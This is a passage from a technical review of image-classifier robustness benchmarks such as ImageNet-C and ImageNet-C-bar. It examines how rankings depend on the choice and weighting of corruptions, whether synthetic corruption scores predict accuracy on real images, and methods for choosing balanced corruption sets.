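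| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Every robust method has a higher error on the new corruptions than on the old ones, although the ordinary network has about the same error on both. All the robust methods still beat the ordinary network on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian, which adds one type of noise, keeps only an eighth of its improvement over that network, while AugMix and DeepAugment, which alter images in more varied ways, keep more than half.

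Two reversals are larger than the variation between training runs. Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment by 5.7 points and Stylized-ImageNet by 3.1 on ImageNet-C, but trails them by 0.9 and 0.8 points on ImageNet-C-bar. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian also has lower error than AutoAugment on the original corruptions (17.0% against 19.4%) but higher error on a matching set of new ones (23.8% against 21.0%).

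The other ranking changes involve pairs that are nearly tied on one of the two benchmarks. ANT leads AugMix by 0.4 points on ImageNet-C, less than AugMix's standard deviation, and trails it by 1.5 on ImageNet-C-bar. AutoAugment and Stylized-ImageNet are 2.6 points apart on ImageNet-C but 0.1 apart on ImageNet-C-bar.

Methods that nearly tie on one set of corruptions can also differ on another. AugMix and Patch Gaussian have almost identical errors on ImageNet-C but are 4.2 points apart on ImageNet-C-bar, so a developer who tested only on ImageNet-C would miss the difference.

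Much of the ranking stays the same, however. DeepAugment with AugMix comes first on both benchmarks, and DeepAugment alone comes second. Of the 28 pairs among the eight networks, 24 keep their order.

The reversals depend on very few corruptions. When Mintun and colleagues left out blue noise and the checkerboard, the averages were 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 57.4% for the ordinary network. On the CIFAR-10 images, the whole gap comes from one corruption, which shifts the colours apart as a poor lens does. Without it, the two methods would have average errors of 19.8% and 19.9%. There is therefore good evidence that Patch Gaussian's large lead over AutoAugment disappears on unfamiliar corruptions, but much weaker evidence that AutoAugment is the better method.

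### Models that don't rely on augmentation

Mintun and colleagues also tested five published models whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as architecture or much more training data.

| Model | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 with weakly supervised training | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| ResNeSt-50d | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| ViT-S (a transformer) | 44.5 | 41.1 |
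| Noisy Student EfficientNet-B0 | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |

Three of the five models do better on the new corruptions, and none does much worse. This is further evidence that ImageNet-C-bar isn't simply harder than ImageNet-C. Only ResNeSt and ViT-S swap places in the ranking, and they are just 0.1 points apart on ImageNet-C.

Comparing across the two tables gives a much larger reversal. The ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix beats ViT-S by 3.5 points on ImageNet-C but loses to it by 7.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar. The choice of corruptions seems to matter most when only one model has had training suited to the benchmark. This comparison can't isolate the cause, though, because it includes only one network of each kind, and the two differ in architecture and training settings.

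Mintun and colleagues chose the corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, and some, such as concentric sine waves, rarely occur in photographs. A second designer listing everyday corruptions would probably include some noise and blur again, so the rankings would change less. Similarity between training images and test corruptions doesn't explain every result. The improvement from training on Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints pictures in the style of paintings, shrinks by two thirds on ImageNet-C-bar, even though the repainted pictures look unlike any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training mainly helps with damage to fine detail, which is less common in the new set.

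### How much weight would change the order?

Changing the weights of the existing corruptions can change which method ranks first, even if no new corruptions are added. Laugros and colleagues published scores for the eight noise, blur and pixelation corruptions and for the other seven. These scores are enough to calculate the weights at which the top method changes among three of the methods.

Let $w$ be the share of the total weight on noise, blur and pixelation, divided equally within each group. The scores are then

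$$\begin{aligned}
S_{\mathrm{ANT}} &= 60w+68(1-w)=68-8w\\
S_{\mathrm{AugMix}} &= 66w+65(1-w)=65+w\\
S_{\mathrm{DeepAugment}} &= 59w+63(1-w)=63-4w
\end{aligned}$$

ANT beats AugMix when $68-8w<65+w$, that is, when $w>1/3$. DeepAugment has the lowest error in both groups, so it ranks first at any weight.

| Weight on noise, blur and pixelation | ANT | AugMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 67.0 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
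| 33.3% | 65.3 | 65.3 | 61.7 |
| 53.3% (as in ImageNet-C) | 63.7 | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| 100% | 60.0 | 66.0 | 59.0 |

The published scores are rounded to whole numbers, so the true break-even point could be anywhere between about 22% and 44%. ImageNet-C is above that range at 53%, so rounding doesn't affect which of the two is ahead on the current benchmark.

Whether ANT deserves its lead depends on how many separate abilities the eight noise, blur and pixelation corruptions test. If each of the other seven corruptions counts once, ANT stays ahead only if these eight together count as more than 3.5. If they are treated as versions of one problem, they get an eighth of the total weight and AugMix wins by almost two points. If noise, blur and pixelation count once each, they get 30% of the weight and AugMix is narrowly ahead, although rounding makes that result uncertain.

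New corruptions can also change the rankings. ImageNet-C doesn't cover border (a plain frame) or obstruction (a plain square). Averaged over these two corruptions, AugMix's corruption error is 56.5, compared with 64.5 for ANT and 66 for DeepAugment.

Adding only these two corruptions to ImageNet-C would not change the order, with DeepAugment at 61.5, ANT at 63.8 and AugMix at 64.5. ANT's total over the fifteen original corruptions is 27 points lower than AugMix's, and each added corruption of this kind would reduce that lead by 8 points on average, so four would put AugMix ahead. DeepAugment's lead over AugMix is 70 points and would shrink by an average of 9.5 each time, so it would take eight to reverse their order. Because of rounding, the true counts could be a few higher or lower.

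Eight variations on a blank patch would be a strange benchmark and would repeat one test, much as ImageNet-C repeats noise. The calculation is more useful as a measure of how secure each lead is. ANT's lead over AugMix depends on a defensible but debatable choice of corruptions. DeepAugment would lose its lead only if blank frames and patches made up about a third of the total weight.

### Averaging errors or counting wins

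How a benchmark combines its results can change the ranking even when the corruptions stay the same. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, distinguish benchmarks that average numerical scores, as ImageNet-C does, from those that use only the order of the models on each task. Using only the order stops one extreme result from dominating, but ignores how large each difference is.

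Mintun and colleagues' results show how much the choice of corruptions can matter. On ImageNet-C-bar, Stylized-ImageNet has an average error 1.9 points lower than the ordinary network's, but its error is higher on six of the ten corruptions. Its average is lower because it does much better on a few corruptions, including by 13.9 points on blue noise, and is only slightly worse on most of the six.

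Counting wins can even fail to produce a ranking. On the same ten corruptions:

- ANT beats AutoAugment on six.
- AutoAugment beats the ordinary network on six.
- The ordinary network beats ANT on six.

Each of the three classifiers loses to one of the others on most of the corruptions. Some of the margins are under a point and might disappear if the classifiers were retrained, but such cycles aren't unusual. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in a benchmark of 23 language models, using measures of accuracy and efficiency in place of corruptions, and found them in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

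Awarding points for each model's position on each task avoids cycles, but adding a new model can then change the order of two old ones. Zhang and Hardt relate this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from voting theory. According to the theorem, no method of combining rankings of three or more models can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that a model that beats another on every task must rank above it, which is the same principle that keeps ResNet-50 ahead of ResNet-18. Another is that the order of two models must not depend on which other models are present.

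Ranking models by mCE produces no cycles, and adding a model doesn't reorder the others, because each model's score is independent of the other models in the comparison. But the ranking does depend on the choice of AlexNet as the baseline.

A geometric mean would remove that dependence on AlexNet. It is one of the alternatives to the plain average that Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) discuss in *The Benchmark Lottery*. If $E_c$ is a model's total error on corruption $c$ and $A_c$ is AlexNet's, then over $n$ corruptions

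$$\left(\prod_{c}\frac{E_c}{A_c}\right)^{1/n}=\frac{\left(\prod_{c}E_c\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_{c}A_c\right)^{1/n}}$$

With a geometric mean, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking, because every model's errors are divided by the same baseline errors. But equal proportional reductions count equally, so reducing the error on one corruption from 10% to 5% counts as much as reducing the error on another from 80% to 40%.

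The method of combining results also affects how easily a developer can train for the test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in training to put a given model in first place. On a set of 24 language tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks when the benchmark ranked models by average score and 22 when it ranked them by average win rate against the other models. The calculation assumes that training on one task doesn't improve results on the rest. In ImageNet-C, training on one type of noise improves results on several other corruptions, so a developer would probably need to train on fewer of them than such a calculation suggests.

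### How unstable are rankings in general?

Model rankings in other fields also depend on the choice of tasks, sometimes to a greater degree. Dehghani and colleagues ranked more than 55 models on every possible subset of the eight language tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. On a benchmark of 19 visual tasks, the ranking of 32 models on a single task had an average Kendall correlation of only about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative.

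Two of those 19 tasks use the same pictures, one for counting objects and the other for judging distance. Dehghani and colleagues point out that this gives the pictures double weight, much as including several types of noise gives noise extra weight in ImageNet-C.

Zhang and Hardt went further and searched for the weights that would change a ranking most. They imagined replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones, which makes the task noisier but shouldn't change which model is better at it. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the labels in task $j$ stays correct, model $i$'s total score becomes

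$$\bar{s}'_i=\sum_{j}\left(\alpha_j s_{ij}+(1-\alpha_j)p_j\right)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is its original score and $p_j$ is the score on the randomised part. That second part is the same for every model, so it can't affect the ranking. Only the $\alpha_j$ matter, and they act as weights.

Under the most damaging task weights found, 11% of model pairs changed order on GLUE, an older set of language tasks, and 54% did on the much more varied Open LLM Leaderboard. Even when every task on the leaderboard kept at least half its weight, 13% of pairs changed order. Across the benchmarks, the more model rankings differed from task to task, the more a change of weights could alter the final ranking (correlation 0.96).

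For the seven networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's table, no weighting of the corruptions can change the order of 16 of the 21 pairs, so at most five pairs (24%) could change order.

A stable ranking doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. Zhang and Hardt note that one task copied many times gives a perfectly stable result. Adding three more types of noise to ImageNet-C would make its ranking change less when any one type is removed, but would test almost nothing new. A more varied set of corruptions would be more informative, but its ranking would depend more on how the corruptions are weighted, so its designers would have to justify the weights more carefully.

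These searches find extreme cases, and an ordinary change of tasks usually changes rankings less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that random subsets of tasks usually gave rankings fairly close to the full one. In the worst case, though, the rank correlation was −0.19, so the subset slightly reversed the order. A designer who picks fifteen corruptions has only one set, and can't tell from the resulting scores whether it is typical.

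Recent results for corruptions are also mixed. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) compared the model rankings produced by 17 image corruptions in a benchmark that compares networks with people. The rankings from every pair of corruptions were positively correlated, but only some pairs agreed closely. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applied 49 types of corruption to models that answer questions about pictures. Qwen3-VL-30B had the lowest mCE on one set of questions and InternVL3.5-14B on another, so the best model changed even though the corruptions stayed the same. The ranking also changed when the researchers measured how much performance each model lost instead of its total errors.

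## Do scores on synthetic corruptions predict accuracy on real images?

Synthetic corruption scores predict accuracy on some kinds of real images but not on others. Networks that cope well with artificial blur also tend to cope well with blurry photographs, but they have little or no advantage on a fresh set of ordinary photographs. Two papers from 2020 came to seemingly opposite conclusions, largely because they used different kinds of test:

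- Degraded photographs have damage that arose in the scene or the camera, such as fog, blur or poor exposure.
- Recollected photographs are mostly undamaged, but people gathered them in a different way, place or time from the training images. ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet are examples.
- Changes of style show familiar objects as paintings, cartoons or toys, as in ImageNet-R.

### Effective robustness

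A network that makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs usually makes fewer on other images too. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, which is how much more accurate a network is on shifted images than its clean accuracy predicts.

To find out what to expect, they took 78 standard networks, which had no special training for robustness, and compared their accuracy on clean and shifted images. The points lie close to a straight line once both axes use a logit scale, which stretches the ends near 0% and 100%:

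$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x)=a\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here $x$ is a network's clean accuracy and $\beta(x)$ is its expected accuracy on the shifted images. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ separately for each test set. If $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the clean images and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted ones, the effective robustness of network $f$ is

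$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\bigr)$$

Suppose the line predicts 64% accuracy on new photographs for a network with 76% clean accuracy, and 67% for one with 79%. If a training method raises a network's clean accuracy from 76% to 79% and its accuracy on new photographs from 64% to 67%, its effective robustness is still zero, because any standard network with 79% clean accuracy would do as well. If the network had instead reached 70% on new photographs, its effective robustness would be 3 points.

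A network can also have high effective robustness because its accuracy fell on all images but fell less on the shifted ones. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images that a training method brings. A useful method has to improve both measures. In one of the study's tests, a network had to label a video frame and its near-identical neighbours correctly. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on one set of videos, but they were 8.5 points less accurate on those videos than the ordinary network.

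### Newly collected photographs

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. For the nonstandard networks, they compared robustness to synthetic corruptions with effective robustness on real images.

| Real test set | Correlation with corruption robustness |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (single video frames) | 0.61 |
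| YTBB-Robust (single YouTube frames) | 0.52 |

They found no correlation on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 networks got them wrong. They concluded that an average over many synthetic corruptions isn't a comprehensive measure of robustness that also predicts robustness to natural shifts.

The ImageNet-V2 result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly ($r^2$ = 1.00), which leaves very little for a corruption score to explain. Among the more accurate networks, even the notable exceptions are only 1 to 2 points above the line fitted to clean accuracy, and the standard error due to chance is about half a point for a score on 10,000 photographs. ObjectNet is a better test because its line fits less tightly ($r^2$ = 0.95), and the correlation is practically zero there.

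Researchers also disagree about how much distribution shift ImageNet-V2 contains. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that the usual accuracy drop of 11 to 14 points shrinks to 3.6 points after correction for statistical bias in how the dataset was built.

Training experiments give some support to the higher correlations on video frames. On the YouTube frames, a ResNet-50 trained with JPEG compression was 6.3 points more accurate than the ordinary one, and its effective robustness was 5.4 points. Training with Gaussian noise added 4.0 points of accuracy. These gains weren't consistent across the other natural test sets, and Taori and colleagues leave the cause open. One possible cause is that online video is also compressed, so the compressed training images resembled the test frames.

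Brightness and Gaussian blur were among the single corruptions that best predicted accuracy on recollected photographs. But networks trained on either one had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs, so a corruption can predict accuracy fairly well without being useful for training.

Training on much larger and more varied sets of images helped most, though not reliably. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on the re-collected photographs, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored −0.2.

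### Real blur

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which introduced DeepAugment, Hendrycks and colleagues tested the claim that robustness to synthetic corruptions is separate from robustness to real ones. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They compared networks on these photographs and on the four types of synthetic blur in ImageNet-C.

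| Network | Clean error (%) | Error on ImageNet-C's blurs (%) | Error on real blurry photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| + speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| + style transfer | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| + attention layers | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| + pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| + AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| + DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
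| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| + adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

Every change that reduced error on the synthetic blurs also reduced it on the real ones. The correlation between the last two columns is 0.87. Without the adversarially trained network, which does badly on everything, it rises to 0.94.

Better clean accuracy doesn't explain this result. Among the other nine networks, clean error is almost unrelated to error on synthetic blur (a correlation of 0.02), and errors on synthetic and real blur are just as strongly linked after controlling for clean error. The clearest example is the network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, whose error rate is slightly higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's on clean images but 7 points lower on real blur.

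But across these nine networks, each one-point drop in error on synthetic blur goes with a drop of only about a third of a point on real blur. The set of 1,000 real photographs is also too small to separate AugMix, DeepAugment, pretraining and ResNet-152. Their error rates are all within 0.6 points of one another, and each has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings on blur and on ImageNet-R a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Their blur experiment supports this claim for blur, but they did not collect matching photographs of real noise, snow or fog.

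### No single measure of real-world robustness

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the same training methods on changes in style and on shopfront photographs from Google Street View. For the shopfronts, they trained networks to recognise 20 types of business in photographs from the United States, Canada and Mexico, then tested them on photographs from France. The ordinary network's error was 27.2% on new photographs from North America and 56.7% on those from France.

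The table shows by how many points each method reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) and its error rates on real images. A negative number means the error increased.

| Added to ResNet-50 | mCE on ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-R | French shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 10.9 | 3.9 | 1.1 | not tested |
| Speckle noise | 8.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.7 |
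| Style transfer | 7.4 | 2.0 | 5.4 | −2.6 |
| AugMix | 11.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| DeepAugment | 16.3 | 4.5 | 6.1 | −2.4 |

Pretraining and AugMix reduce the mCE by nearly the same amount and help about equally with real blur, but AugMix helps far more than pretraining with the paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R. Style transfer gives the smallest gain on ImageNet-C and the second-largest on ImageNet-R. The mCE alone would have predicted the blur results fairly well but the ImageNet-R results poorly.

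DeepAugment has the best mCE but is among the worst methods on the French shopfronts. It also raised the error on North American shopfronts by 3.3 points, so it seems to have made the network worse at this task in general. Robustness to corruptions can't be expected to help much when the images differ in the architecture of the buildings.

The same was true of clothing photographs that varied in size, viewpoint and how much of the garment was hidden. No method raised the ordinary network's average score of 55.1 on these changes by more than about 3 points, and most of the gain matched a general improvement at the task.

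A network that scores better on synthetic corruptions can score worse on ImageNet-A. The network with DeepAugment and AugMix has a lower (better) mCE than the pretrained one, 53.6 against 65.8, but it classifies 3.9% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 11.4% for the pretrained network.

The two groups of researchers disagree less about the data than about what to conclude from it. Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment with AugMix had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-R, at 11.2 points. They base their claim that robust training brings little or no benefit mainly on re-collected photographs and video. Hendrycks and colleagues base their more favourable view on blur and style, but report that no method helped everywhere. Results vary even among degraded photographs, since training that improved ImageNet-C scores did not help with the badly exposed photographs in ImageNet-ES.

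### Does similarity explain the disagreement?

Mintun and colleagues propose a way to reconcile the two papers. In their experiments, training on one transformation helped with another when both changed a network's internal features in similar ways. They suggest that robustness to a synthetic corruption likewise carries over to a real one if the two are perceptually similar, and probably doesn't if they are dissimilar. The 2020 papers used different synthetic and real images, so the synthetic images may have resembled the real ones more closely in one paper than in the other.

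Many of the results fit the idea that robustness carries over when the synthetic change resembles the real one. Artificial blur resembles real blur, and methods that disturb texture help with paintings, whose texture differs from that of photographs. ImageNet-C has no corruption that reproduces the look of French shopfronts.

Mintun and colleagues did not use real images to test the idea that robustness carries over between similar changes. The idea could easily be made to fit any result afterwards by calling two changes similar because robustness carried over between them, which would be circular. A proper test would measure the similarity first and then predict which gains will carry over.

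Their measure can't be applied directly to most real photographs because it compares each image's features before and after a change, and a blurry photograph from Flickr, for example, has no sharp version to compare it with. ImageNet-ES would be a reasonable place to start, since its photographs show existing ImageNet pictures under different camera settings and can be paired with the originals. If the idea holds up, benchmark designers could use it to choose corruptions, and Mintun and colleagues recommend looking for those most similar to real damage.

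### Street scenes in bad weather

A larger comparison of synthetic and real damage comes from semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in a picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, used models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, taken in ordinary weather. They tested these models on two sets of images:

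- the 500 Cityscapes validation images, altered with each of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions
- ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog.

They used only the third of the five severity levels, because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong for this kind of task. The models include 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features), ranging from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023).

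The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions for a class divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over all classes. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the models' scores on synthetic images with their scores on real images.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all fifteen | All conditions | 0.759 |
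| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A model's worst score on the fifteen corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its mean score did. Two other measures of accuracy gave broadly similar results, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.86.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones when comparing models, and even that researchers don't need to photograph the real conditions. This goes further than their results for single corruptions, which they describe as not universally reliable. Someone choosing a model for driving in fog would learn little from the synthetic fog score, since a correlation of 0.349 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between models. Even a high correlation shows only that models that do better on one test tend to do better on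 the other, not how accurate any of them will be in real snow.

The low correlation for brightness isn't surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter and night makes them darker. A corruption that darkened images might correlate better. It is harder to explain why ImageNet-C's fog had a lower correlation with real fog than its frost did. The synthetic fog doesn't get thicker with distance, which may be part of the reason, but neither does the frost.

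The difference between fog and frost may also be partly chance. If the 26 combinations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and 0.40 to 0.85 for frost. Many of the models are closely related, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Synthetic snow had the highest correlation, even though Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to a person. Designers therefore can't judge by eye which corruptions will be good predictors. This doesn't contradict Mintun and colleagues' proposal, because they measure similarity inside a network.

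### Does the correlation survive control for clean accuracy?

The segmentation study compares old and new models of very different quality and reports no control for clean accuracy. A modern network probably beats UNet on clean, noisy and snowy street images alike, so some of the 0.759 correlation could come from general quality. Effective robustness was designed to remove this problem.

A partial correlation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that clean accuracy has the same correlation $a$ with the synthetic scores as with the real ones. The correlation that remains after one controls for clean accuracy is then

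$$r_{\text{partial}}=\frac{0.759-a^{2}}{1-a^{2}}$$

If $a$ is 0.6, the result is 0.62, so most of the relationship remains. The result falls to 0.33 if $a$ is 0.8, and to about zero if $a$ is 0.87. The study doesn't report the values needed to tell which $a$ is closest to the truth.

The results for single corruptions suggest that a classifier's general quality doesn't fully determine its scores. If it did, all the correlations should be high, but those for fog and brightness are low. Brightness is the most informative case because it lowers accuracy less than most of ImageNet-C's corruptions, so scores on it are probably close to clean scores. Brightness scores barely predict accuracy on night images, so clean accuracy probably doesn't predict it well either. Clean accuracy could still explain much of the result for snow.

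Researchers could settle the question by fitting a line that predicts ACDC scores from clean scores, then checking whether synthetic scores predict which models lie above it. Besides the scores the study already used, they would need only the clean scores.

### From segmentation to stereo vision

Two of the same researchers have extended the conclusion to disparity estimation, a task for which they had no test on real images. Disparity estimation means finding how far each point shifts between the left and right pictures of a stereo camera. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so the shift gives their distance. *DISPBENCH* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses ImageNet-C's corruptions because no one had collected stereo photographs of bad weather with the correct disparities.

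The paper justifies this with the segmentation result, which it treats as proof that these corruptions can stand in for real changes. Its appendix calls it "a safe assumption" that the same would hold for another task, but that sentence refers to optical flow (tracking motion between frames), not disparity.

There are reasons to doubt the assumption. A segmentation model has to recognise what is in a picture, whereas a stereo model has to match small details between two pictures. Noise that differs between the two pictures could ruin the matching but leave a car easy to recognise. In the benchmark's tests, noise raised the average error of some models from under ten pixels to as much as 100.

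Agnihotri and colleagues also compared corruptions on computer-generated scenes with the same corruptions on real driving photographs, and found no correlation between performance on the two. They infer that corrupted computer-generated scenes do not represent real-world corruption, so driving simulators are unsuitable for testing robustness to it. But the comparison includes only two architectures, and the inference again assumes that corrupted real photographs can substitute well for real bad weather. Testing that assumption would require stereo photographs taken in rain, snow and fog, with measured distances.

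## How can a more balanced set of corruptions be chosen?

A designer can balance a benchmark by finding out which corruptions overlap, sorting them into categories and taking the same number from each. Laugros and colleagues, who developed this method, found that it makes benchmark scores slightly better at predicting robustness to natural shifts. Researchers can also keep an existing list of corruptions and change how they weight or report the results, or which corruptions they set aside for the final test.

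### Adding only corruptions that don't overlap

In May 2021, Laugros and colleagues suggested adding a corruption to a set only if its overlapping score with every corruption already there is zero. The score estimates how much training on each of two corruptions helps with the other. A set built this way should be balanced, because no two corruptions test the same ability. Each addition should also increase the set's coverage, since robustness to the existing corruptions doesn't imply robustness to the new one.

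The rule works best for a designer who starts with an empty list. If they added Gaussian noise first, they would then reject shot noise and impulse noise. A designer who started with all of ImageNet-C would add border and obstruction but keep all three noises, because the rule never removes corruptions. The eight noise, blur and pixelation corruptions would still make up 47% of the list, down from 53%.

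The result also depends on the order in which the designer considers the candidates. Suppose haze overlaps with both dimming and glare, but dimming and glare don't overlap with each other. A designer who starts with haze has to reject the other two, while one who starts with dimming can add glare, so the same rule can produce a set of one corruption or two.

A limit of exactly zero is also very strict, because chance differences between training runs can produce a small positive score and exclude a useful corruption. A tolerance of, say, 0.1 would help, though the designer would have to justify the number. If only one algorithm represents all noise, a training method that happens to suit that algorithm will appear to handle noise in general. Laugros and colleagues offered the rule as an example of good practice and wrote that more refined criteria were possible.

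### Sorting corruptions into categories

Their fuller method, which Laugros and colleagues published in July 2021, allows corruptions to overlap but spreads the overlap evenly. It has five steps:

1. Collect a broad list of candidate corruptions. They used forty.
2. Train one network with each candidate and one on clean images only, then compute the overlapping score for every pair. Forty candidates make 780 pairs.
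3. Write each candidate's scores as a vector, a list of numbers that describes its pattern of overlap.
4. Group the vectors with a clustering algorithm called K-means. They stopped at six groups, the corruption categories.
5. Choose $n$ of the categories and draw $k$ corruptions from each.

K-means begins with $K$ provisional centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In this way it tries to make the following sum small, where $v_i$ is the vector of corruption $i$ and $\mu_j$ is the centre of group $G_j$:

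$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ \sum_{i\in G_j}\lVert v_i-\mu_j\rVert^{2}$$

An invented example with four candidates shows how this works. Each row is one candidate's vector.

| | Grain | Specks | Haze | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Specks | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Haze | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Frame | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The vectors for grain and specks are only 0.3 apart, while grain and haze are 1.4 apart. With three groups, the best solution puts grain with specks and gives haze and frame a group each. With two groups, it puts haze and frame together, although they don't overlap at all, only because neither has much in common with the others.

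The number of groups matters, and a category can end up containing corruptions that simply fit nowhere else. Laugros and colleagues checked their six categories on 21 finished models and found average correlations of 0.67 within categories and 0.10 between them. This is good evidence for the six categories as a whole, because the researchers had formed them from a separate training experiment. An average of 0.67 could still include one category whose corruptions are only weakly correlated with each other.

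These categories are defined differently from ImageNet-C's four families. Hendrycks and Dietterich grouped fog and brightness together because both relate to weather. The newer method groups two corruptions together if training on them has similar effects, regardless of their appearance or origin.

### Number of categories, balance and size

To test whether the categories are useful, Laugros and colleagues generated many benchmarks from them. They calculated how strongly models' robustness on each benchmark correlated with their robustness on each of five sets of real images: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. They then averaged the correlations. Their code, in bds-ailab's *common_corruption_benchmark* repository, shows how to generate 1,000 benchmarks for given values of $n$ and $k$. It also tests each robust model alongside a plain counterpart.

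They varied one property of the benchmarks at a time.

| Property varied | Corruptions in the benchmark | Mean correlation with the five real sets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 6, from two categories | 0.668 |
| | 6, from three categories | 0.694 |
| | 6, from all six categories | 0.716 |
| Balance | 12, two from each category | 0.740 |
| | 12, spread most unevenly | 0.680 |
| Size | 6, from all six categories | 0.716 |
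| | 12, from all six categories | 0.740 |
| | a larger set, from all six categories | 0.748 |

They measure balance by the standard deviation of the number of corruptions per category. This is zero when each of the six categories supplies two corruptions, and about 1.5 when one category supplies five, another three and the other four one each.

Spreading the corruptions evenly across categories mattered more than increasing their number. The most uneven sets of twelve did worse than sets of six with one corruption from each category. Going from six to twelve corruptions raised the correlation by 0.024, and going beyond twelve raised it by only another 0.008.

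The two averages from the check on 21 models help to explain these results. Suppose that the scores for every corruption have a variance of 1, with correlations of 0.67 within categories and 0.10 between them. A designer wants the average score on $m$ corruptions, of which $m_i$ come from category $i$, to predict robustness to a new corruption from a randomly chosen category. The covariance between the two is then $(0.67+5\times0.10)/6=0.195$ on average, however the designer spreads the $m$ corruptions. Only the variance of the benchmark's score, $M$, changes:

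$$r=\frac{0.195}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M)}},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(M)=\frac{1}{m^{2}}\left(m+0.67\sum_i m_i(m_i-1)+0.10\sum_i m_i(m-m_i)\right)$$

For six corruptions, the average correlation $r$ is 0.29 if they come from two categories, 0.33 if they come from three and 0.39 if they come from six. Twelve corruptions give 0.41 if they are spread evenly across six categories, or 0.37 if the split is five, three, one, one, one and one. Eighteen spread evenly would give 0.42, and no number of corruptions could give more than 0.44. The score of a lopsided set changes mostly with one category, so it is little help in predicting the others.

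These values are lower than the measured ones because they are for single corruptions, not whole sets of real images. But they change in the same direction in all three experiments and flatten out in the same way as the benchmark grows.

### How much better is ImageNet-Syn2Nat?

Laugros and colleagues used the method to build ImageNet-Syn2Nat, a benchmark meant to predict how robust an image classifier will be to natural shifts. Its mean correlation with the five real sets is 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C and 0.650 for ImageNet-P. ImageNet-P is Hendrycks and Dietterich's companion benchmark to ImageNet-C, and it tests whether a model's predictions stay the same as an image changes gradually.

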